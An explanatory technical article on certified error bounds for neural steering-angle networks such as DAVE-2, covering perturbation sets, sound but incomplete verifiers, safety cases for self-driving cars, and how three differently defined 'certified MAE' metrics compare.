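# Certified error bounds for steering-angle networks and what they contribute to a self-driving safety case

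## Steering networks, certificates and safety cases: the background

A steering-angle predictor is a neural network that takes an image from a car's front camera and outputs the angle at which to steer. It is a regression network, which outputs a continuous quantity, whereas a classifier picks a label from a fixed list ("stop sign", "pedestrian"). A certified error bound for such a network is a mathematical proof that the output stays within a stated range for every image in a stated set, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by a little pixel noise. Anyone who wants to put a driving system on the road has to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe. A proof can be strong evidence, but how much it contributes depends on which images it covers and on what stands between the network's output and the wheels.

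### From camera image to steering command

The standard example of a steering network is NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which steered a car on public roads using a single camera. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described the system, and *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) called it PilotNet. Both names are still in use.

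The network is small, with about 250,000 adjustable parameters. Its input is an image with three colour planes, each 66 pixels high and 200 wide, or 39,600 numbers in all. A fixed first layer rescales these numbers. Five convolutional layers then slide small windows of weights across the picture and record how strongly each patch matches a learned pattern. In the first three, the window is 5×5 and moves two pixels at a time, so the picture shrinks at every layer. In the last two, it is 3×3 and moves one pixel at a time. Three fully connected layers then reduce the result to a single number. Training adjusts both kinds of layer together, and Bojarski and colleagues warn that there is no clean break between the parts of the network that handle perception and the parts that handle control.

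The network is trained to imitate a human driver. The NVIDIA team recorded video together with the driver's steering (about 72 hours of it by March 2016) and adjusted the weights to minimise the mean squared difference between the network's command and the driver's. Because a competent driver rarely strays, the recordings hold few examples of recovery, and a network trained on them alone drifts off the road. The team therefore added artificially shifted and rotated views, each paired with a command that would bring the car back in two seconds. On a typical drive near the team's New Jersey office, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. Bojarski and colleagues ended with a list of remaining work, which included finding methods to verify the network's robustness.

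### What the number measures

DAVE-2 outputs 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres, rather than a steering angle. This makes the command independent of the car's geometry. Using 1/*r* instead of *r* also avoids an infinite value when the car goes straight, because 1/*r* passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns.

Later researchers have often kept the architecture and trained it instead on recorded steering angles from a public dataset that the online-education company Udacity released. Then one has to ask: the angle of what? The steering-wheel angle is how far the driver turns the wheel in the cabin. The road-wheel angle is how far the front tyres turn relative to the car's body. The steering ratio relates the two, and in passenger cars it is commonly somewhere around 15 to 1. For a slow-moving car with wheelbase *L* (the distance between the axles) and road-wheel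 angle δ, simple geometry gives

$$\frac{1}{r} \approx \frac{\tan\delta}{L}.$$

An "error of 10°" could refer to the angle of the steering wheel or of the tyres. In a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase and a 15:1 steering ratio, turning the steering wheel 10° turns the tyres two-thirds of a degree, and the car follows a gentle curve of radius 240 m. Turning the tyres 10° puts it on a radius of 16 m, which is roughly a street corner. Rescaling makes reported errors even harder to interpret. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) reports that the Udacity angles came divided by 25, while Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, describe angles normalised to run from −1 to 1.

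The usual summary of accuracy is the mean absolute error, or MAE. With test images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, recorded targets $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and network *f*,

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f(x_i)-y_i\right|.$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) is in the same units as the angle, so it is easy to read, but it is also easy to read too much into. Errors of 1°, 1°, 1° and 17° have an MAE of 5°, and so do four errors of 5°, although only the first list contains an error that might put a car off the road. Root-mean-square error, which weights large errors more heavily, is 8.5° for the first list and 5° for the second. An average error is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because most driving is nearly straight. Deng and colleagues calculate that a network that always outputs zero has a root-mean-square error of 0.207 on the Udacity test set, on their normalised scale. Their trained DAVE-2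 reached 0.106, about half that.

The training target is the steering angle one person chose at that moment, which is not necessarily the correct one. In a retrospective on the project, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) put the typical standard deviation of human drivers' position around the lane centre at 20 cm. The group eventually stopped using the human path as its training target because it produced poor driving when combined with the artificial shifts. They switched to a lane centreline marked by human labellers.

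### Which changes to the image count

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, meant to make the network err. Steering networks are vulnerable to such changes, much as classifiers are. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* gives an example in which the predicted angle moves from −4.25° to −2.25°. Deng and colleagues tried five attacks on three steering networks, and four of the five succeeded about 98% of the time on average when given full access to the network's internals. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the output by more than 0.3 on the normalised scale, a threshold they had to choose.

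Proving that no perturbation does much harm requires an exact statement of which perturbations are in play. That is the perturbation set. Two common choices measure the distance between images, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

$$\ell_\infty:\ \max_j |x'_j-x_j|\le\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \ell_2:\ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (x'_j-x_j)^2}\le\varepsilon$$

Under ℓ∞, every pixel value may change by at most ε, independently of the others. An ℓ2 bound instead limits the total change, however it is distributed across the image. Shifting all 39,600 values of a DAVE-2 image by 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, produces an image at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.78 from the original. But an ℓ2 bound of 0.78 also allows a single value to change most of the way from black to white while the rest stay the same. Such sets are too large to check image by image, since even the one-step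 ℓ∞ set contains up to 3 to the power 39,600 distinct digital images, a number with nearly 19,000 digits.

Another approach describes the change by a few parameters with a physical meaning. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, treat rotation, scaling, shearing, contrast and brightness this way. For contrast α and brightness β, each pixel value becomes

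$$x'_j=\min\bigl(1,\max(0,(1+\alpha)x_j+\beta)\bigr),$$

and the perturbation set is every image that some α and β in stated ranges can produce. Rotation by up to two degrees has just one parameter. Yet a rotation that a passenger would hardly notice can turn a pixel at the edge of a lane marking from white to asphalt grey, which takes the image far outside any small ℓ∞ set. A proof about pixel noise therefore gives no cover against rotation, and a proof about rotation gives none against noise.

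Weather is even harder to express as a formula. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, used an image-augmentation package to add rain and fog to driving images, then measured what fraction of the steering predictions stayed within a threshold. This is a good test, but it covers only the images the software generated.

### Attacks from below, certificates from above

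Fix an image *x* with target *y*, and a perturbation set *S*(*x*). The quantity of interest is the worst error anywhere in the set:

$$W(x)=\max_{x'\in S(x)}|f(x')-y|.$$

Computing *W* exactly is usually infeasible for a network of realistic size. An attack searches the set for an image that causes a large error, and the error it finds is a lower bound on *W*. A failed attack proves very little, since a better one might succeed. A certificate gives an upper bound on *W*, with a proof that no image in the set can cause a larger error.

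Suppose the recorded angle is 5° and the network predicts 6° on the clean image. An attack pushes the prediction to 8°, an error of 3°. A verifier (the program that constructs the proof) returns a certified output interval from 2.5° to 9°, so the error cannot exceed 4°. The true worst case therefore lies between 3° and 4°. The average of this upper bound over a test set is the worst-case certified MAE, which is easy to confuse with several similarly named quantities.

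A verification method is sound if it never reports a false guarantee. Here, that means the certified output interval contains every output the network can produce on the perturbation set. The interval does not have to be tight, and usually it isn't. For example, if two units in a network both copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output subtracts one unit from the other, the output is always 0. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two units as unrelated and returns the range from −1 to 1, which is sound but too wide to be of much use.

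Real verifiers do better than this, but the same kind of slack enters at each nonlinear step. The most common such step, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so its graph is a bent line. When only the input's range is known, say −1 to 2, a standard method is to replace the bent line with the triangle that encloses it, because straight-edged convex shapes are easy to propagate through the next layer. Each triangle includes some outputs that the real network never produces. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) note in *PRIMA* that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the number of layers, and their method reduces it by enclosing several units jointly. Exact verifiers exist, but their running time is exponential in the worst case.

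The approximation makes the verifier incomplete, meaning that it may fail to prove a property that is true. In the example above, suppose a user will accept an error of at most 3.5°. The attack found no error above that limit, but the verifier could not prove that none exists, so the user cannot tell from these results alone whether the network exceeds the limit or the bounds are too loose.

### Where a proof would go: the safety case

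A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, arguments that link the claims together, and evidence for each claim. The stated use includes an operational design domain (ODD), which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as the specific conditions under which the system is intended to operate. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft United Nations rules require manufacturers to submit a safety case. The responsible UN forum has since approved the regulations, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

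In a toy safety case, the ODD is dry motorways, by day, at up to 100 km/h, and the claim is that electronic noise in the camera will not make the car leave its lane. The argument is that noise in this camera never changes a pixel value by more than 2/255, that no change of that size moves the steering command by more than 1°, and that a car whose steering is off by 1° still stays in its lane. Laboratory measurements of the camera support the first premise, a certificate for the network supports the second, and an analysis of how the vehicle moves supports the third.

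The certificate supports only the middle step of the argument. It holds only around the images the verifier checked, and the car will encounter different images on the road. If the camera turns out to be twice as noisy at dusk as the certificate assumes, the proof remains valid but the safety argument fails until someone excludes dusk from the operational design domain (ODD) or obtains a certificate for the larger noise.

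### How current systems differ

NVIDIA had dropped the single steering output by 2020. In their retrospective, Bojarski and colleagues explain that a steering angle does not determine a real car's path, which also depends on the vehicle's dynamics and on the surface and sideways slope of the road. An angle also doesn't indicate where the car is meant to go next, and it is hard to combine with a separate obstacle detector. The newer PilotNet produced a three-dimensional trajectory, and an independent controller steered the car.

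Recent models have gone much further in the same direction. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and predicts about six seconds of driving as 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. Curvature is 1/*r*, the quantity DAVE-2 outputs. Alpamayo-R1's successor, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), has 34 billion parameters, more than 100,000 times as many as DAVE-2, and its public example configurations use six cameras with four frames from each. These are still regression outputs, but a diffusion model generates the trajectory by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. The same images can therefore lead to different trajectories, so "the output for this image" needs a definition before anyone can bound it.

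The vehicles that carry passengers also surround the network with other components. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, another that generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds detailed maps to the inputs and warns that a pure pixels-to-steering design risks failures nobody can explain. A Waymo vice president said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors increasingly rely on single end-to-end systems. This is a rival's description, and at least one end-to-end product does have a safeguard. NVIDIA says its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end AI stack alongside a parallel classical safety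 stack. In cars like these, a wrong output from one network may not reach the wheels, and a proof that bounds the error in that output leaves most of the system unexamined.

The steering-angle predictor is thus a convenient research stand-in because it is small enough for verifiers to handle, its error lies on a single scale, and the data are public. However, the name DAVE-2 covers more than one network. The version that Deng and colleagues attacked takes 128×128 images and has 6.3 million parameters, about 25 times as many as the original, so two bounds "for DAVE-2" may apply to quite different networks.

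## Why certification research concentrated on classifiers

Most certification methods were first developed for image classifiers and extended to steering networks later, if at all. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, still describe the robustness of regression models as "less explored". The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) informally calls a model robust if small perturbations leave its outcome unchanged or within a certain tolerance, but its formal definitions of robustness and certification are for classifiers. Research concentrated on classifiers largely because a classifier, unlike a regression network, comes with its own specification.

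### The margin property

A classifier computes one score per class, and its label is the class with the highest score. Write $h_i(x)$ for the score of class *i* and *y* for the label of the unaltered image. The label stays the same everywhere in the perturbation set *S*(*x*) if

$$\min_{x'\in S(x)}\bigl[h_y(x')-h_i(x')\bigr]>0\quad\text{for every other class } i.$$

The difference in brackets is the margin. The user has to choose the perturbation set but doesn't have to choose anything about the output, because the threshold is zero, where the label changes.

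The property also provides a natural score for verifiers, the share of test images for which they can prove it. Müller and colleagues report such counts for a small digit-recognition network when every pixel may change by up to 0.026. The network classified 960 of 1,000 test images correctly, and for 842 of these no attack had found a counterexample. Their verifier, PRIMA, certified 510, while two rival tools certified 441 and 429. These counts make it easy to rank the tools and to see how many images remain undecided, which was 332 for PRIMA.

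### Choosing a tolerance

A steering output is a real number, and almost any change to the image moves it in some decimal place. Requiring it to stay exactly the same would fail every useful network, since a network that steers has to respond to the picture. The property therefore needs another number. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, write it as

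$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;\|N(x)-N(x_0)\|_\infty\le\delta,$$

where *N* is the network, $x_0$ the original image and δ the tolerance. Classifier certificates have an ε too, but nothing that corresponds to δ.

Researchers have drawn tolerances from different sources. Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, suggest that someone locating a camera in a scene 100 m across might accept an error of 0.5 m. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, cites the quality contract between a carmaker and its supplier, and the uncertainty of the labels. Cheng found that differences of 10 pixels were very common when labelling the centre of a lane twice in the same 1,280-pixel-wide image.

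Label uncertainty is a good reason not to set the tolerance below 10 pixels. It gives no upper limit, because how consistently a person clicks a mouse is unrelated to how far a car can stray before it leaves its lane. A contract only records an earlier choice. For a safety argument, the tolerance would have to come from the vehicle and the road, so it would presumably change with speed and lane width.

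Certification percentages are also hard to compare when they depend on a tolerance, since every image passes if the tolerance δ is large enough. The result also depends on whether the tolerance is measured from the network's prediction or from the recorded angle. In the earlier example, the recorded angle was 5°, the network predicted 6°, and the certified output interval ran from 2.5° to 9°. With a tolerance of 3.5°, the image passes if we measure from the prediction, because the farthest point of the interval is 3.5° away, but fails if we measure from the recorded angle, where the farthest point is 4° away. Bukhari and colleagues measure from the prediction, so a network that is consistently wrong can satisfy their property. Cheng measures from the recorded angle, which tests accuracy and stability together.

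### What the tools accepted

In 2022 Müller and colleagues wrote that "few verification methods consider the regression setting". To their knowledge, nobody before them had analysed the full-size DAVE-2 steering network. Work on Neurify, an earlier verifier, had used a heavily scaled-down version and treated it as a binary classifier. β-CROWN, one of the strongest verifiers of the time, supported only classification and only ReLU activations, and Müller and colleagues expected that extending it to regression would not be easy.

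Bukhari and colleagues ran into the same gap when they tried to use existing verifiers. They built a small robot car that follows a track made of LEGO road plates. Its network has 234,136 parameters, takes a grey image of 112×112 pixels, and outputs the coordinates of the track's centre. To prove the tolerance property, they first tried α,β-CROWN, which incorporates β-CROWN and had won the recent verification competitions, but found it unsuitable for regression without modification. They then tried four other verifiers through a common front end. One returned "unknown", two rejected the network's operations, and one returned a generic error. Another tool, NNV, produced intervals too wide to be of much use. When every pixel of the normalised image could change by up to 0.001, the interval for the horizontal coordinate ran from 9 to 107. At 0.01, it ran from 1 to 112, the full width of the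 image.

Not all of these difficulties are specific to regression. Bukhari and colleagues trace the rejections to max-pooling and tanh layers, which many tools can't handle in a classifier either. Loose bounds are a more likely explanation for the wide intervals than the one they give, that the network is sensitive to its input. They had trained a second network to satisfy the property, and it did so much more often under attack, but its intervals were no narrower. The only points specific to regression are the trouble with α,β-CROWN and their observation that the tools' worked examples are mostly about classification.

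The file format was awkward too, though it didn't rule regression out. Most verifiers read properties in a language called VNN-LIB. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the language supported only searches for an input that satisfies some conditions, so anyone who wanted a proof for all inputs had to negate the property by hand. For a tolerance of 2° around a prediction of 6°, the user had to search for an image in the perturbation set whose output is below 4° or above 8°. If the verifier proves that there is none, the property holds. The old format could express this output condition, which is two comparisons with constants joined by "or". The new version, defined formally in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), also lets a query refer to several runs of the same network. A user can now search for two similar images whose steering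 outputs differ by more than 2°, without first fixing a reference prediction.

Tool support has largely caught up. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe at least five benchmarks with numerical outputs:

| Benchmark | What the network outputs | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL | remaining useful life of an aircraft component | 400–800 |
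| ml4acopf | settings for a power grid, with a check for violated limits | 22–402 |
| NN4Sys | predictions used inside databases and video streaming | 1–308 |
| cGAN | distance to a vehicle in a generated camera image | 5 |
| LinearizeNN | control command for a taxiing aircraft | 4 |

Twelve of the thirteen competing tools entered at least one of these. The winner, α,β-CROWN, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, entered every benchmark. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, so missing features may no longer take long to add.

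None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a road vehicle's steering angle. The five regression tasks also have few inputs. DAVE-2 has about fifty times as many input values as the largest of them, while one image-classification benchmark has up to roughly 150,000. LinearizeNN is the closest to steering because its controller works from camera images. But a generative network produces those images from four numbers (the aircraft's position and heading, plus two that vary the surroundings), and the verifier only has to cover ranges of these numbers.

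Scoring is still all-or-nothing, as it is for class labels. A tool earns ten points for each property it correctly proves or refutes, and nothing extra for a narrower output interval, so the benchmark's designers must fix the acceptable range in advance. For ml4acopf, they adjusted the perturbation size and the permitted violation by checking whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. This is a sensible way to set a contest's difficulty, but it doesn't show how large a violation a power grid can tolerate.

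### How much harder regression is

For the verifiers described so far, a single numerical output is if anything the easier case. They can compute a certified output interval whatever the output stands for, and the documentation page auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, for the library underneath α,β-CROWN, shows how to get one for each output neuron. With a centre *c* and tolerance δ, the property is

$$f(x')\ge c-\delta\quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\le c+\delta$$

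for every *x*′ in the perturbation set. These are two linear constraints. A classifier with 200 classes, such as the TinyImageNet network in the competition, has 199 margins to keep positive. A certified output interval is also useful before anybody has agreed on a tolerance, because each reader can compare it with their own.

The type of output matters more in randomized smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of the input. A smoothed classifier returns the most common label, so one unusual label counts as only one vote. The obvious equivalent for numbers is the average, which a single extreme output can shift by any amount. For example, 999 outputs of 2° and one of 10,000° average about 12°. Rekavandi and colleagues note that earlier work on averaging therefore assumed bounded outputs. They drop that assumption and discard the most extreme outputs before averaging the rest.

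This problem is mild for steering because steering angles have natural bounds, and Zhang and Frank use them as an example of such an output. If an engineer clips the output to ±25°, changing the output for one copy in a thousand can move the average by at most 0.05°.

### Reducing regression to "inside or outside"

A tolerance also turns a regression problem into a classification problem, and Rekavandi and colleagues make the connection exact. Suppose the user accepts any output from 4° to 8°. Each noisy run of the network then lands either inside or outside that region, so the network and the region together form a binary classifier. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and suppose that runs on the original image land inside with probability at least $p_A$. The user also picks an acceptance probability *P*, the chance of landing inside that must survive an attack. The guarantee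 then holds for every perturbation whose ℓ2 size is at most

$$R=\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(P)\right).$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, choosing *P* = 50% gives $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the certified radius of a smoothed binary classifier. If 90% of runs land inside, the radius is 1.28σ at *P* = 50% and 0.44σ at *P* = 80%.

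The 50% means something different for classifiers and steering networks, though. A smoothed classifier takes a majority vote, so any label with more than half the votes wins. For a steering network, knowing that a single noisy run will land in the accepted region half the time is a weak guarantee. Getting an output a car could use takes another step, such as taking the median of many runs. If more than half of the outputs lie between 4° and 8°, so does their median.

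The reduction discards how far an output falls outside the accepted range, so 8.1° and 40° are treated the same. A network with rare, slight misses gets the same radius as one with equally rare but large misses. Zhang and Frank object that this reduces the function's behaviour to "a simple binary outcome" and loses information about how the output changes near the image. Their own certificates use the variance of the noisy outputs and the slope of the smoothed function. On a task of estimating a handwritten digit's rotation, the slope information gave significantly tighter certificates than the method of Rekavandi and colleagues. Neurify's two-class version of a driving network has a similar drawback, since a proof that the class stays the same doesn't limit how much the steering changes within that class.

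### Training against an explicit tolerance

In 2019, Cheng, of the car-parts supplier DENSO, proposed keeping the numerical output and building the tolerance into training. The network estimates the horizontal position, in pixels, of the centre of the car's own lane. Ordinary training penalises every deviation from the label. In Cheng's version, the penalty is zero if the prediction lies within Δ of the label, and beyond that it depends only on the distance to the edge of the tolerance. Training therefore focuses on predictions outside the tolerance. With Δ = 0, the method is ordinary mean-squared-error training.

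The provable version adds perturbations by letting each value that a chosen inner layer receives for a training image vary by up to κ, then computing the resulting output interval. The penalty is the distance by which each end of that interval falls outside the tolerance, averaged over the two ends and then squared. For an example in angles instead of pixels, a label of 5° and a tolerance of 3.5° make everything from 1.5° to 8.5° acceptable. An output interval from 2.5° to 9° exceeds that range by 0.5° at the top and not at all at the bottom, so the average is 0.25° before squaring. Cheng recommends starting with ordinary training, then introducing the tolerance, and only then raising κ from zero.

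If the total penalty reaches exactly zero on the training set, a guarantee holds for any image, including one the network has never seen. If the image's values at the chosen layer are all within κ of those for some training image, the network's output is within Δ of that training image's label. Cheng tried the method on highway images from TuSimple, a public lane-detection dataset, and describes the experiment as preliminary.

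The guarantee's output bound is explicit, but its input condition is harder to interpret. The perturbation set consists of values inside the network, and it is hard to tell which camera images fall within it. Cheng chose an inner layer because starting there avoids much of the computation and looseness of carrying bounds through the whole network, and may implicitly cover changes that affect the entire picture. But an engineer who has measured the camera's noise in pixels would still have to prove that noise of that size keeps the inner values within κ.

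## Three different quantities called certified mean absolute error

A certificate covers one image and those close to it, but papers usually report one number for a whole test set. For regression networks, that number is often called certified error or certified MAE, and researchers have used such names for at least three calculations. One averages the largest errors that the proofs allow. Another averages the ordinary errors on unaltered images, leaving out every image without a certificate. A third averages the measured errors after adding a fixed penalty for each image without a certificate. For the same network and images, the first can be 10° and the second 1°, while the third can take almost any value, depending on the penalty.

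Three camera frames are enough to show the differences. Suppose that negative angles steer left, and that a verifier has returned a certified output interval for each frame under some fixed amount of pixel noise:

| Frame | Target | Prediction | Certified output interval | Error on the unaltered image | Largest error the interval allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1° | −2° to 3° | 1° | 3° |
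| B | 10° | 9° | 4° to 12° | 1° | 6° |
| C | −5° | −8° | −25° to 1° | 3° | 20° |
| Average | | | | 1.67° | 9.67° |

### The largest error the proof allows

Write the certified output interval for an image as [*l*, *u*] and the target as *y*. The distance between the target and an output grows as the output moves away from the target in either direction, so over a whole interval it is largest at one of the two ends. No image in the perturbation set can therefore cause an error above the larger of |*l* − *y*| and |*u* − *y*|. Averaging this over the *n* test images gives

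$$\text{worst-case certified MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(|l_i-y_i|,\;|u_i-y_i|\bigr).$$

In frame C the ends of the interval lie 20° and 6° from the target, so the frame contributes 20°. The average over the three frames is (3 + 6 + 20)/3, or 9.67°.

In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) used the squared version of this bound for a network that estimates how much fuel an engine has received. They called it the robust mean squared error and trained the network to minimise it. Müller and colleagues report the absolute version for a full-size DAVE-2 steering network.

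The same quantity can be written in another way that is easier to interpret. If *m* is the midpoint of the interval and *w* = *u* − *l* its width, then

$$\max(|l-y|,|u-y|)=|m-y|+\frac{w}{2}.$$

So the bound is large if the interval is wide or its midpoint is far from the target. In Frame C, the interval has a midpoint of −12°, 7° from the target, and a half-width of 13°.

### Why the averages come in a fixed order

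For any single image, four errors line up. Let *x*ₐ be the image that an attack finds, and *W*(*x*) the true worst error over the perturbation set, as before. Then

$$|f(x)-y|\;\le\;|f(x_a)-y|\;\le\;W(x)\;\le\;\max(|l-y|,|u-y|).$$

The left-hand inequality requires that the perturbation set contain the unaltered image and that the attack keep the image with the largest error among those it has tried, including the original. An attack that returns its last attempt instead can yield a smaller error than the unaltered image does. The middle inequality holds because *x*ₐ belongs to the perturbation set, and the last holds because the verifier is sound.

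Since the inequalities hold for each image, they also hold for the averages:

standard MAE ≤ MAE under attack ≤ true worst-case MAE ≤ worst-case certified MAE.

The last step works for averages and for any other summary that cannot fall when every error rises, so the median, every percentile and the maximum keep the same order.

Usually nobody knows the true worst-case MAE, but Wong and colleagues could compute it because their network has a single hidden layer of 32 units. An exact solver went through all 1,000 test cases in 15 to 20 minutes. The network reads two sensors, and the perturbation set allows an error of 1% in each reading from one sensor and 0.1% in the reading from the other. They report relative errors, so each error is divided by its target, which doesn't affect the order. (It would be a poor choice for steering, where the target is often zero.)

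| Mean relative error | Ordinary training | Training on the certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered readings | 6.61% | 10.78% |
| Random noise | 8.76% | 10.89% |
| Attack | 43.88% | 16.40% |
| Exact worst case | 45.63% | 16.51% |
| Certified bound | 50.09% | 16.84% |

With ordinary training, the certified bound is more than seven times the error on unaltered readings. Only about 4.5 percentage points of that gap come from looseness in the bound. The remaining 39 points are errors that some permitted set of readings causes. Random noise from the same perturbation set barely raises the error, so a noise test alone would have missed almost all of this increase.

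For a full-size steering network, Müller and colleagues report lower and upper bounds on the worst-case MAE, but not its exact value. The MAE on unaltered images is 7.37°. When every pixel may change by up to 1/255, the MAE is 9.41° under attack and the certified upper bound is 10.17°, so the true worst-case MAE on those images is known to within less than 1°. At 2/255, the two figures are 11.46° and 17.05°, a gap of more than 5°.

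### Interval width as a companion measure

The width *u* − *l* doesn't depend on a target, so a developer can compute it on any recorded video, even without steering data. Width reflects only sensitivity to the perturbation and the looseness of the verifier, while worst-case certified MAE also includes inaccuracy on the unaltered image.

In the steering results, increasing the perturbation from 1/255 to 2/255 raises the certified MAE by about two-thirds, from 10.17° to 17.05°, but more than triples the average width, from 5.30° to 17.03°. The certified MAE grows more slowly because most of the 10.17° is error the network already makes on unperturbed images.

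For a single image, the largest allowed error is at least *w*/2, and it is at most |*f*(*x*) − *y*| + *w* because the interval contains the prediction on the unaltered image. A wide interval therefore guarantees a poor certified error, but the error can also be poor with a narrow interval if the prediction is inaccurate.

A network that outputs 0° for every picture can't steer, but it has lower certified errors than the network in the table. Its intervals have zero width, and its errors on the three frames are 0°, 10° and 5°, with or without noise. Its worst-case certified MAE is therefore 5.0°, about half the other network's 9.67°, and its largest certified error is 10° instead of 20°. Only the error on unaltered images shows that it is the worse network, with a standard MAE of 5.0° against 1.67°. That is a good reason never to read a certified error without the standard MAE beside it.

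### Average error among certified inputs

Zhang and Frank define a quantity with a similar name and a very different meaning. Their method gives each test input a certified radius $r_i$, the largest perturbation for which the output provably stays within a tolerance of the prediction, with a stated statistical confidence. For a chosen perturbation size *R*, they keep only the inputs whose radius is at least *R*, and average the errors on the unaltered versions of those inputs:

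$$\text{MAE among certified inputs}(R)=\frac{1}{|S_R|}\sum_{i\in S_R}|\hat y_i-y_i|,\qquad S_R=\{i: r_i\ge R\}.$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the prediction. (In their main experiment the outputs are rotation angles, so they measure distance around the circle and count 175° and −175° as 10° apart.)

With a tolerance of 5° around the prediction, frames A and B are certified because the farthest points of their intervals are 3° and 5° from the prediction. Frame C is not certified because its farthest point is 17° away. The average error over A and B is 1.0°, which is lower than the standard MAE of 1.67°. The score improves because the network's instability in frame C excludes that frame from the average.

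This average doesn't bound any error under attack. To get a bound, one has to add the tolerance. If *g* is the certified network, ε the tolerance and *x*′ any permitted image, then

$$|g(x')-y|\le|g(x')-g(x)|+|g(x)-y|\le\varepsilon+|g(x)-y|.$$

That gives an upper bound of 6.0° on the average error under noise for frames A and B, but no bound for frame C. The intervals themselves give a tighter bound of 4.5° for A and B, because they contain more information than a pass at 5°.

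Zhang and Frank tested 100 images of rotated handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10°. With their main method, the MAE among certified inputs falls from 4.36° at *R* = 0.05 to 1.94° at *R* = 0.25. Over the same range, they report that absolute certified accuracy, the share of all test images that are certified at *R* and predicted to within 10° of the truth, falls from 95% to 5%. Every image certified at *R* = 0.25 was also accurate, so the 1.94° that they describe as "exceptional precision" is an average over five digits. With the tolerance added, the bound for those five is 11.94°, and the other 95 have no guarantee at that radius.

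The average can also rise. Over the same range of *R*, it goes from 3.56° to 5.65° for α-smoothing, the rival method of Rekavandi and colleagues, and from 3.49° to 7.36° for a simpler version of Zhang and Frank's own method. Whether it rises or falls depends on whether the inputs that keep their certificates at larger *R* are also the ones with the smallest errors. The comparison also uses different noise levels for α-smoothing (0.06 for absolute accuracy, 0.12 for average error), so its coverage and its error come from two differently smoothed networks.

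It is sensible to measure how accurate the network is on inputs where its output can be shown to be stable. A car that computed a radius for each frame could slow down whenever the radius was too small, and the error on the remaining frames would then matter. But Zhang and Frank report 5 to 10 seconds per certificate on a data-centre GPU, which is too slow for a moving car. Even offline, the figure means little without the share of inputs that were certified.

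### A fixed penalty for a missing certificate

Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, keep every image in the average and penalise the ones without a certificate. Their task is to work out a camera's position from a picture. At perturbation size *r*, the error for one image is

$$e_K(r)=\|g(x+\delta)-p^*\|_2+K\cdot\mathbf 1[r>R(x)],$$

where δ is a perturbation of size at most *r*, *p*\* the true position and *R*(*x*) the certified radius. The last term is *K* if the perturbation is larger than the radius and zero otherwise. The certified median error and certified mean error are the median and mean of $e_K$ over the test images. The later work on α-smoothing uses the same formula.

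To continue with the three frames, suppose an attack finds errors of 2°, 4° and 9°. Frames A and B have certificates and C does not. With *K* = 10° the three values are 2°, 4° and 19°, and their mean is 8.33°. With *K* = 30° the mean is 15.0°. The median is 4° both times, and no choice of *K* would change it, because fewer than half of the frames carry the penalty. In general,

$$\text{mean of }e_K=\text{mean measured error}+K\times\text{share of images without a certificate}.$$

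The certified mean error combines a test result with a coverage figure, and *K* sets their relative weight. Readers who have both figures can calculate the mean for any *K*, but they can't recover the figures from the mean alone. Rekavandi and colleagues report that α-smoothing lowered the certified median error at every perturbation size, and they give two reasons: the smoothed positions were more accurate, and the radii were larger, so fewer images received the penalty. Readers can't tell from the curve how much each contributed.

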